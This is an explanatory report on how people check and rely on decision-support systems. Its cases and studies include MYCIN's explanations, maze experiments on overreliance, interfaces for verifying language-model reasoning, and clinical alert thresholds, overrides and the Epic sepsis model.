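Users can also start defending their first answer, and a delayed recommendation may then change as little as the anesthesiologists' calls to a senior physician did. Suppose a user is right 60 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, the computer is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 44 percent of cases, with the computer right in 32 percent and the user in 12 percent. If the user keeps the first answer in a random half of the disagreements, joint accuracy will be 70 percent, lower than the computer's accuracy alone. To do better than the computer alone, a user who disagrees with it must be at least 2.7 times as likely to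 keep a right answer as a wrong one.

Deciding first gives this user information that an early recommendation would have hidden. When the user and the computer agree, they are right 86 percent of the time, and when they disagree, the computer is right only 73 percent of the time. Disagreement is therefore a sensible reason to look at the case again. If the user had seen the computer's answer first, agreement would mean less, because the user might have adopted that answer.

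Writing an answer first doesn't always protect users from the computer's mistakes. Four people in the Weasel experiment did this and still repeated the program's omission.

A new technologist who cannot interpret the panel gains little from a program that waits for a first answer, and a guess made only to unlock the advice is a poor basis for a critique. AIDA could help somewhat earlier because it monitored each step and could flag the first antibody that someone wrongly ruled out. For users who don't know how to begin, a designer could offer a worked example or a list of possibilities to investigate. This would influence which possibilities they consider, but that may be acceptable when the alternative is a guess.

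## Evaluating the computer's reasoning: how users check it

A pilot with no time to draw a route starts from the computer's answer and has to judge it from whatever the interface displays with it. If the storm planner recommends a southern route, the pilot needs to see the steps behind it, such as which forecast the planner used and how far each leg is from the storm. The pilot also needs a standard to judge those steps by, such as knowing that a three-hour-old forecast is too old for summer thunderstorms. Checking is only worthwhile if it takes less work than planning a route by hand.

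An interface can meet some of these needs but not others. A printout of every calculation shows all the steps but might be too long to read during the flight. A pilot can quickly check a map that shows the forecast's age on each leg, but a passenger wouldn't know what age is acceptable.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that expose errors

An explanation helps users check an answer only to the extent that it would look different if the answer were wrong. A flight-planning tool might tell a pilot, "This route avoids every forecast storm." That may be true, and it would reassure most pilots, but the tool could display the same sentence for a route that misses a storm by two miles. "This route passes two miles from the storm, according to a forecast from three hours ago" gives the pilot grounds to reject the route.

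Suppose the planner is right 80 percent of the time, and compare two invented styles of explanation.

| Style | Looks sound when the answer is right | Looks sound when the answer is wrong | Chance the answer is right if the explanation looks sound | Chance it is right if the explanation looks faulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasive | 95% | 90% | 81% | 67% |
| Exposes errors | 95% | 30% | 93% | 22% |

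An explanation in the persuasive style should hardly change what the pilot believes. But both styles look equally good when the answer is right, so a pilot who has seen only right answers can't tell which style the planner uses. A survey about whether the explanations are clear and convincing could also miss the difference.

### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, asked a physician questions about a patient's infection and applied rules to identify the bacteria and recommend drugs. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Diez, 2004) describes it as widely considered the first expert system with a real ability to explain itself. According to *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues), its designers wanted explanations to make its decisions "acceptable, justifiable, and instructive". Making decisions acceptable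 is persuasion, but the commands the designers built also let physicians look for errors.

When MYCIN asked a question, the physician could type WHY to see the rule that needed the answer, and WHY again to see what that rule's conclusion was for. HOW showed where an earlier conclusion had come from. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in the hospital. The commands revealed this chain:

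| Conclusion | Grounds | Strength of the rule | Command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bacteria can grow with or without oxygen | Rule 27 | 0.8 | HOW |
| They belong to the family Enterobacteriaceae | Gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to grow with or without oxygen, and not caught in the hospital | 0.8 | WHY |
| They are a particular member of that family | A blood sample from a sterile source, and a match with that member's known properties | 0.9 | WHY, a second time |

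A rule's strength is how strongly it supports its conclusion if all its grounds are certain, with 1 meaning proof. When the physician used HOW to ask for the source of the finding that the bacteria were gram-negative (a staining test result), MYCIN displayed "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered. A physician who had misread the laboratory report could discover the mistake from this response.

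HOW questions could also reveal that MYCIN's conclusion was less independent than it looked. In one of Scott and colleagues' examples, MYCIN ranked *E. coli* first with a certainty of 0.74 and *Bacteroides* second with 0.70. In response to a HOW question, it listed three rules that supported *E. coli*, along with the physician's earlier answer that the bacteria might be *E. coli*, with a certainty of 0.3. A physician who took the ranking as a second opinion would therefore be counting their own suspicion twice. MYCIN combined two certainties *a* and *b* for the same conclusion as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). Assuming the three rules would have contributed the same without the physician's answer, they would have given *E. coli* a certainty of about 0.63, since 0.3 + 0.63 × 0.7 = 0.74, and *Bacteroides* would have ranked first.

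The commands showed users a rule but not the reasons to believe it. The rule about hospital infections presumably reflects the different mix of bacteria that patients meet in hospitals, but it doesn't include this reason. If the mix had changed since an expert supplied the rule, WHY would still have displayed the same text. A physician who knew the field could supply the missing reason and question it, but one who didn't could see the steps and have no standard for judging them.

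MYCIN could also explain why it had rejected a possibility. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it cited the only rule that could have led to that conclusion and the condition that failed, which was that the bacteria had to be round. This was an advance on programs that could explain only the answer they gave. But the user had to think of streptococcus first, and no command could show rules that were missing from the system.

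Lacave and Diez add that it was hard to get a coherent argument out of a long chain of rules. Later systems tried to fix these faults. NEOMYCIN could explain its strategy as well as its individual rules, and XPLAIN could justify its steps from a causal model of its field. These improvements did not spread far, and in 2004 Lacave and Diez found that most expert systems gave worse explanations than MYCIN had. Scott and colleagues did not test whether WHY and HOW helped physicians catch wrong conclusions.

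### What a check is worth

Even a physician with good commands has to decide whether to use them. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer. Then

value of a check ≤ *p* × *d* × *L*

If an answer has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, a check has a 60 percent chance of finding the error, and the error would cause a loss of 100, the check is worth at most 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3. It is worth less if the user finds the error but can't correct it, or if checking sometimes leads the user to reject a right answer. If the check takes time or effort that the user values at more than 3, the user does better to skip it.

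The value shrinks as the computer improves. The table assumes that a check costs 2 and that users always correct the errors they find.

| Chance of error | Most a check is worth | Best choice for the user | Errors left per 1,000 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 12 | Check | 80 |
| 5% | 3 | Check | 20 |
| 3% | 1.8 | Skip | 30 |
| 1% | 0.6 | Skip | 10 |

Between the second and third rows, the computer's error rate falls from 5 to 3 percent, but more errors reach the outcome because users stop checking. Users are still better off, because the total cost per 1,000 answers falls from 4,000 for errors and checks together to 3,000 for errors alone.

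This reasoning fails when someone else bears the loss. Patients who receive the wrong drug care about the 20 or 30 errors, not the minutes the physician saved. If the physician feels only a tenth of the patient's loss, a check at a 5 percent error rate is worth 0.3 to the physician and 3 to everyone combined. Users also have to guess the error rate *p* from experience. A computer that is wrong 5 percent of the time has about a 36 percent chance of giving 20 right answers in a row, and a user who sees such a run may conclude that it hardly ever fails.

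A better explanation can make checking worthwhile again. At a 3 percent error rate, if the explanation raises the chance of finding an error from 60 to 90 percent, a check is worth 2.7, which is more than the effort it takes, and only 3 errors per 1,000 remain. Halving the effort of a check would also make checking worthwhile, but 12 errors per 1,000 would remain.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) apply this kind of cost-benefit reasoning to overreliance. They argue that people choose, perhaps without noticing, between accepting the computer's answer, solving the problem alone and verifying the answer. Many researchers had instead attributed overreliance to mental biases or misplaced trust. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes verifying much easier than the alternatives, but should do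 little if reading it takes as much effort as solving the problem.

### Five experiments with mazes

To test this, the researchers used mazes because they could vary the difficulty without changing anything else. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached from the starting point. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people in pilot studies achieved alone. For some groups, it also explained its suggestion by highlighting a path to the exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

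In the first study, some of the 340 people recruited online solved easy mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones (25 by 25), and the rest solved only hard ones (50 by 50). Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted path made no detectable difference in either. In hard mazes it reduced overreliance, and an additional analysis found that it also raised accuracy. The researchers had expected a benefit in medium mazes too, so the theory did not predict well how hard a task has to be before an explanation helps.

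The later studies varied the cost and the reward of checking:

- Some people received the path as written directions ("left, up, right..."), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who saw no explanation at all.
- For 15 people, the part of the path beyond the first illegal wall crossing appeared in blue. None of them accepted a wrong suggestion. Each saw only about three, so the true rate could still be above zero.
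- When the pay for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions.
- People offered 100 credits to solve a maze with only the AI's suggestion could choose an explanation for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 credits more for highlighted paths in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighted paths than for written directions.

The written directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, so access to the steps was evidently not enough. With the blue path, the program nearly did the checking for the user, because it marked where the path crossed a wall. A real system could do that only if it could detect its own error, and then it should probably correct the answer instead of coloring it.

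Mazes are an unusually favorable case for explanations. If a path reaches an exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right, even if the computer found it another way. It therefore doesn't matter here whether the explanation reflects the real computation, though this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to edit a chain of thought. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately used perfect explanations and warn that real systems seldom provide them. They also point out that highlighting the words or image patches that most influenced a program's answer gives only incomplete information about how the program works.

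### Why explanations so often fail to help

Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that studies showing a benefit had used an AI more accurate alone than either the person or the two together. In that situation, an explanation can raise joint accuracy simply by making people accept more of the AI's answers. Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the user 60 percent. If an explanation raises the user's acceptance rate from 70 to 90 percent for right and wrong answers alike, joint accuracy rises from 81 to 87 percent. If both are right 80 percent of the time, the same change leaves joint accuracy at 80 percent.

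Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as their participants on three sets of problems, including judging the sentiment of texts and answering questions from a law school admission test. As Vasconcelos and colleagues summarize the results, people were no more accurate when the AI's answers came with explanations than when they saw the answers alone. The explanations seemed to make people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Explanations written by humans had the same effect, so the poor quality of machine-written text was not the whole problem. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) likewise conclude that explanations have rarely helped people working with AI outperform both people alone and AI alone.

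Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the sentiment task was too easy for an explanation to save effort, and that the explanations for the law school questions were too complicated. Both suggestions fit their theory, but they did not rerun either task to test them.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give a different reason. They argue that explanations are useful only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. Making a model easier to interpret or spelling out its reasoning doesn't help unless it makes this possible. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the form of explanation. For example, a program might highlight "surprisingly" and "charming" to explain why it called a film review positive. The reader learns which words influenced the program but still has to read the review to find out whether the reviewer was being sarcastic.

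The two accounts predict the same result for the mazes but different results for the law school questions. If people accepted wrong answers because checking was too much effort, a larger reward for accuracy should help, as it did with the mazes. If the explanations contained nothing that could expose an error, people who were paid more would read them more carefully and still be misled. They might improve by solving the problems themselves, but then a group with no explanations should improve just as much. An experiment that varied both the pay and the explanations could distinguish the two accounts.

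Fok and Weld also distinguish two ways to judge reliance. *Outcome-graded* reliance is appropriate if the answer the user accepted was right. *Strategy-graded* reliance is appropriate if accepting the answer was sensible before the user knew whether it was right. A user who accepts a wrong answer after skipping a check that would have taken more effort than it was worth is overrelying by the outcome standard but not by the strategy standard. Fok and Weld prefer the strategy standard, although they note that users who misjudge their own accuracy relative to the AI's can still perform badly. If an experiment reports only outcomes, readers can't distinguish careless users from those who had good reason to skip a check.

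### AntibioHelp: showing the grounds for a guideline

Some medical guidelines recommend a drug without showing the physician what the recommendation depends on. The physician can follow it for a typical patient, but can't easily tell whether it applies to a patient the guideline doesn't mention. AntibioHelp, a French aid for general practitioners, displays the drug properties that the guideline's experts considered.

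APUA's *AntibioHelp an innovative clinical decision support system*, written by the system's designers, describes the display for a woman with uncomplicated cystitis, a bladder infection. Each antibiotic has its own column, with twelve drugs the physician can prescribe on the left and those the physician should not prescribe on the right. Green boxes mark advantages, such as acting on a narrow range of bacteria, and orange boxes mark disadvantages, such as serious side effects. Taller boxes mark properties that carried more weight in the guidelines. Fosfomycin trometamol, the guideline's first choice, has the most green and the least orange.

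Suppose the patient recently took a fluoroquinolone, so the guideline's recommendation no longer applies. The physician ticks a box to gray out the quinolones, the wider class that includes fluoroquinolones. Six drugs remain, and fosfomycin still has the best balance.

Tsopra and colleagues (2019), in *Helping GPs to extrapolate guideline recommendations to patients*, tested the display in a crossover study of 64 general practitioners. Each physician answered some clinical cases with the guideline's recommendations alone and others with AntibioHelp's explanations as well. When the guideline had no explicit recommendation for the patient, the display reduced the error rate by 41 percent and raised the physicians' confidence by 8 percent. It had no significant effect when the guideline did have one. Using the display took 9 to 22 seconds longer.

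This pattern fits the cost-benefit account. A physician with an explicit recommendation can follow it, so an explanation saves little work. Without a recommendation, the physician has to compare a dozen drugs, and the display makes that comparison much easier. An extra 22 seconds per case would add less than four minutes to the day of a physician who sees 10 such patients.

The experiment tested how well physicians extended recommendations to new patients, so it is weaker evidence about whether they can catch a wrong recommendation. AntibioHelp gave them facts about the drugs as well as an explanation, so some of the improvement may come from the facts. The display could also hide errors, because it shows no box when a property is unknown. A drug whose side effects nobody has studied has no orange box for them and may look safer than a well-studied drug. A gray box marked "unknown" would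 avoid this. The physicians worked on written cases, and the designers still planned a randomized trial in clinical practice.

### Finding the wrong step in a language model's answer

A language model may write a new argument for every question, and any sentence of it can contain an error. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether displaying the same reasoning steps differently helps people find the error. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* was presented at a conference in March 2026.

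The problems came from a collection of grade-school math questions. In one, a bathroom is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, each tile measures 6 inches, and the student must find the floor area in square feet. The width is 60 inches, or 5 feet, and the length is 120 inches, or 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. A wrong solution might convert 60 inches to 6 feet, do every later step correctly, and arrive at 60 square feet.

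Zhou and colleagues used solutions of four to seven steps into which earlier researchers had put errors of nine kinds, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a faulty conversion of units. A language model turned each solution into four displays:

- *Plain text* showed the steps as ordinary paragraphs.
- *Interactive text* showed one step at a time, with buttons to move forward and back.
- The *program* display wrote each step as a line of simplified computer code and tracked the value of each variable.
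- The *graph* drew each quantity as a node and connected it to the quantities calculated from it.

All three interactive displays also kept the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution. Each quantity had the same color wherever it appeared.

The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates and excluded four whose times suggested guessing or distraction. Each of the remaining 125 used one display to check ten solutions, nine of which were wrong. They had to judge whether each solution was correct and, if not, name the wrong step.

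| Display | Right judgments | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Each interactive display was significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. The graph had the highest scores, but the differences among the three interactive displays were not significant. The improvement may therefore come mostly from features they share, such as showing the problem next to the solution, rather than from drawing the reasoning as a graph. Testing plain text with only the problem summary and colors added would help settle this, and that display would be much simpler to build.

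The judgment scores need to be read with some caution because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90 percent, higher than the average with any display. A display could therefore have raised scores merely by making students more suspicious. Because each student saw only one correct solution, the study provided little evidence about false alarms, which matter a lot when most of the computer's answers are right. Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions and might have tired the students.

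The share of wrong steps identified is better evidence, since someone guessing among four to seven steps would be right only 14 to 25 percent of the time. The graph reduced the share of wrong steps that users failed to identify from about 34 to 15 percent.

The time differences are unreliable. No comparison between two displays was significant, and times within each group varied by around 40 seconds. The paper also reports the same test result (*H* = 13.12, *p* = 0.004) for judgments, wrong steps and times. Three different measures would almost never produce identical values, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. Still, the times suggest that the students did not have to work much more slowly to reach their higher accuracy.

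Students' preferences did not match any single measure of performance. They were most satisfied with the graph, found the program most engaging, and most wanted to study math with the interactive text. Only 57 percent of those who used the program were neutral or positive about its step-by-step presentation, compared with 97 percent of those who used the graph. This may be because some students were not used to reading code.

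### Long arguments and cited sources

Current models usually produce many more than seven steps. At the graph group's pace of about 10 seconds per step, checking 300 steps would take 50 minutes, probably longer because the user would have to remember earlier steps. If only one step were wrong, checking 30 at random would find it at most 10 percent of the time.

A graph could save more work here than it did in the experiment, because the user can start at the answer and follow the connections backward. If the answer depends on only 40 of the 300 steps, checking those takes about seven minutes. But this works only if the connections are right. A language model that draws the graph might omit a step the answer depends on, and the user would then not check that step.

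Users can also check a claim against the source the model cites, without having to work out the answer themselves. Suppose a model tells a pilot that the aircraft may take off in the current heat and cites a page in the aircraft's manual. The pilot may not be able to derive the temperature limit but can read it on that page. This exposes an invented citation or a misread number. However, the model chose the passage, and reading it alone does not reveal that the manual is out of date or that another page lowers the limit for short runways.

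Users weigh the effort of checking a citation against the chance of finding an error, as they do with any other check. If the first ten citations hold up, they have less reason to open the eleventh. Displaying the exact source sentence beside the claim makes checking easier, provided that a separate program copies the sentence from the source instead of the model generating it from memory.

### Answers beyond the user's expertise

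The students could easily have solved the tile problem themselves. People increasingly use models for problems they couldn't solve, and then they may lack a standard to check the reasoning against, as well as the time to check it.

Sometimes this doesn't matter, because checking can be much easier than solving. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 works. In the hard mazes, people often went wrong without an explanation, but they could follow a highlighted path and see whether it crossed a wall. Similarly, an employee who could never search a thousand scheduling combinations can still see whether a proposed meeting time clashes with a school pickup, though they can't tell as easily whether a better time exists.

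A diagnosis has no such proof. A patient can check that the program has the right age, symptoms and drugs, which would catch the kind of error that MYCIN's "You said so" could expose. But the patient needs medical knowledge to judge which disease those facts point to, and a clearer explanation doesn't supply that knowledge. A simplified explanation may even make the reasoning harder to check by leaving out the detail that a specialist would have questioned.

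The user could ask a second model to check the first. As with AIDA's overlapping checks, this helps only if the two models tend to fail on different cases. Models trained on mostly the same text may make the same errors, so the user can't tell from their agreement whether both are right or both are wrong.

The model can also write its argument in a formal language, so that a conventional program can check every step. The user then doesn't have to follow the steps, however many there are. As with MeetMate's constraints, the user still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they asked. A theorem about whole numbers may take one line to state formally, but someone has to decide what counts as safe before "the safest route around the storm" can be formally stated.

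## Alerting: when the computer interrupts the user

With an alert, such as the planner's chime for an approaching storm, the computer chooses when to show the pilot information rather than waiting for the pilot to check. Alerts are defined by this timing rather than by their content, so an alert can also be a recommendation or a critique. The chime might come with a new route (a recommendation), a comment on the route the pilot drew (a critique), or just the storm's new position. AIDA's critiques of technologists' errors were also alerts because they appeared without a request.

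Alerts can reveal problems that the user would never have thought to check for. But each alert, correct or not, takes the user's attention away from something else.

### Flags, warnings and hard stops

Alerts differ in how much they leave to the user, as these examples from drug ordering show.

| Type | Example | What the physician still controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive flag | A red mark appears beside the drug | Whether and when to look, and what to order |
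| Interruptive warning | A window covers the order until the physician dismisses it, perhaps with a reason | What to order, but not when to deal with the warning |
| Hard stop | The software refuses the order | Only whether to seek an exception, if there is one |

Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, define a hard stop as an alert that either blocks an action entirely or lets the user proceed only if a third party overrides it. By this definition, the child-welfare hotline's "mandatory" label was a hard stop, because workers needed a supervisor's approval to go against it. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses the term more loosely, for any alert that requires a response before the prescriber can continue, which would include many interruptive warnings.

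A hard stop is easiest to justify when the computer can prove that an action will fail. *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning* (Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2016) describes RADAR, a system that monitors commanders as they plan the response to a fire. RADAR works out *landmarks*, conditions that every successful plan must meet at some point. For a small fire, every plan needs a big or small fire engine, so if neither is available, no plan can succeed and RADAR displays an alert. In one demonstration, it stopped a commander from sending big engines that the station didn't have.

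Such a proof is only as reliable as the program's information. If a neighboring town has lent an engine and nobody has recorded it, RADAR will block a plan that would work. Of seven people the researchers asked, four preferred that these alerts block a plan and three preferred that they only warn about it.

### Where to set the threshold

Most alerts concern probabilities, so the designer has to decide how likely a problem must be before the computer interrupts. Suppose a program scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and alerts a nurse when the score passes a threshold. *Signal detection theory* describes the choice of threshold. Patients with sepsis tend to have higher scores than patients without it, but the scores overlap, so any threshold will miss some patients with sepsis or trigger some false alerts. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients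 with sepsis who trigger an alert, and *specificity* is the share of patients without sepsis who don't.

Consider 1,000 patients, of whom 2 percent have sepsis, and a program with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. Of the 20 patients with sepsis, 16 trigger an alert. Of the 980 without it, 98 also do. Only 16 of the 114 alerts are right, or about 14 percent. In general, with base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*,

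share of alerts that are right = *bs* / [*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)]

The low share comes mostly from the base rate. Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alerts than true ones. Raising the threshold might change the results as follows.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | Patients missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
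| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower | 80% | 90% | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| Higher | 60% | 96% | 12 | 8 | 39 | 24% |

Both rows could describe the same program with different thresholds. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the centers of the curves, called *d′*, measures how well the program separates the groups. It equals *z*(*s*) + *z*(*c*), where *z* converts a share into standard deviations. That gives 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.1 for the lower threshold and 0.25 + 1.75 = 2.0 for the higher one, so the program separates the groups about equally well in both rows. Reducing both misses and false alerts would require a larger *d′*, through better data or a better model.

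The higher threshold removes 59 false alerts but misses four more patients, so it is the better choice only if missing a patient is less than about 15 times as bad as a false alert. For a disease that can kill within days, most people would consider a miss far worse than that. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) notes that designers typically set thresholds low for this reason.

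But this comparison assumes that nurses respond to every alert. Suppose they act on half of the alerts at the lower threshold and 80 percent at the higher one. They would treat 8 patients with sepsis at the lower threshold and about 10 at the higher one. In this example, nurses treat more patients with sepsis at the higher threshold whenever their response rate at the lower threshold is less than three-quarters of their rate at the higher one.

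### How clinicians respond to medication alerts

Hospitals have studied responses to alerts most thoroughly for drug orders. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode 46.2 to 96.2 percent of alerts. In most of the studies, pharmacists or physicians used guidelines and patients' records to judge whether the overrides were appropriate.

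| Reason for the alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Patient's old age | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

(The review's text gives 27 percent as the lowest figure for appropriate kidney overrides, but one study it lists found 12 percent.)

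A high override rate therefore doesn't by itself show that clinicians are careless. They often explained that the patient had tolerated the drug before or that they would monitor the patient, and reviewers frequently agreed. But even a small share of inappropriate overrides can add up. If clinicians override 900 of 1,000 alerts and 80 percent of those overrides are appropriate, the other 180 are inappropriate.

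Results vary too widely for an average to mean much. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78.2 percent of 4,120 kidney alerts, and reviewers considered only 85 of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers judged only 28 of 382 alerts clinically relevant. That study sampled alerts that physicians often overrode, so the figure probably understates how often the system's alerts were relevant.

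### When the computer blocks the order

A hospital might stop clinicians from overriding important warnings. A randomized trial with 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia in 2006 and 2007 tested a "nearly hard stop", an alert that is difficult to override. The alert appeared when a clinician ordered both warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can increase warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. Clinicians gave up the order after 111 of 194 nearly hard stops (57.2 percent), compared with 20 of 148 cases (13.5 percent) under standard practice.

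The researchers ended the trial early because four patients received urgently needed drugs late, the antibiotic in two cases and warfarin in the other two. At the standard-practice rate, clinicians would have given up about 26 of the 194 orders, so the alert stopped roughly 85 more. That might justify the four known delays if it prevented enough bleeding. But the trial counted an alert as successful whenever the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, even if the patient urgently needed it.

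*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 systematic review, warns designers about treatment delays caused by a nearly hard-stop alert. It also found that only interruptive alerts have support from randomized trials. Studies of passive alerts reported positive results, but none assigned clinicians at random.

A hospital can also use tiers, with hard stops for the most dangerous orders, warnings for less dangerous ones and flags for the rest. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that tiers were feasible in single-site studies. Tiers should reduce interruptions, but they don't solve the problem the trial encountered. Warfarin with this antibiotic is a serious interaction that many hospitals would put in the top tier, but some patients still needed the drug at once.

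### The Epic sepsis model

The sepsis example resembles a model that Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released in 2018. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations in Michigan, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that, at a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model triggered alerts for 18 percent of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. According to Patient Safety Solutions, 12 percent of the alerts were correct.

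The model had an *AUC* of 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported much better performance. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis and criticized Epic's reliance on billing codes.

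In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune with their own patients' data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 health care organizations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, and the original's was 0.65 to 0.84. The researchers then found the threshold at which the new version detected 60 percent of sepsis cases in each system.

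| Health system | Threshold score | Patients with sepsis | Specificity | Share of alerts that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest specificity, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon because fewer of its patients had sepsis. When the model was right, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis. This might have helped them start treatment earlier, but the study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

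These figures count each patient once, although the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. If every score above the threshold produced an alert, staff would evaluate 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first would greatly reduce the total, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false.

The results may slightly overstate how well the new version performs. Staff were already receiving its alerts, which may have led them to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. The researchers also had to leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30 percent of the sepsis cases in Michigan.

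### Fatigue or reasonable discounting

*Alert fatigue*, a common explanation for ignored alerts, can mean two different things. Clinicians may receive too many alerts to give each one proper attention, or they may have learned that a particular source is usually wrong and reasonably discount it. A hospital clinician quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described the second: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there."

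The two explanations call for different remedies. If a hospital halves the number of alerts by switching off half of its rules at random, this should help clinicians who are overwhelmed by the number of alerts. It should make little difference if clinicians are discounting alerts because many are wrong, since the same share of the remaining alerts will be wrong.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined 326,203 drug alerts and more than 1.2 million reminders about care such as vaccinations, received by 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept any given reminder with each additional one per visit, and 10 percent less likely with each five-percentage-point rise in the share that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients they saw made no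 difference, and acceptance of six new reminders did not steadily decline after they were introduced.

This is good evidence that neither a heavy workload nor the loss of novelty was the main cause. It doesn't fully separate the effect of the number of reminders from clinicians' discounting of them, because a clinician who has already considered a reminder has good reason to ignore the repeat. The effect of additional reminders is better explained by their number. But clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which is hard to explain if every interruption uses up attention.

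False alerts may not always lead people to ignore true ones. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts about aircraft on conflicting paths, 47 percent of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more of the true ones or respond to them later. They often acted before the alert sounded, evidently because they had already seen the conflict. A physician warned about a rare drug interaction may be unable to judge it at a glance in the same way.

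False alerts can do harm even when people don't ignore them. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) studied a system whose conflict alerts were almost all false. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 73 percent reported a higher workload because of the false alerts and 38 percent reported lower situation awareness.

The clearest sign of discounting comes from alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* shows that clinicians accepted 40 percent of the alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before and, by subtraction, about 96 percent of the others. The difference would not have been so large if clinicians had dismissed alerts without reading them.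 Acceptance was 60 percent in both 2020 and 2024, so the alerts did not lose their effect over time.

In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians overrode 98.9 percent of 101,492 allergy alerts in a single year, and 98.5 percent of the alerts for life-threatening reactions. These overrides look automatic, but they could be reasonable if most records of severe allergies were wrong.

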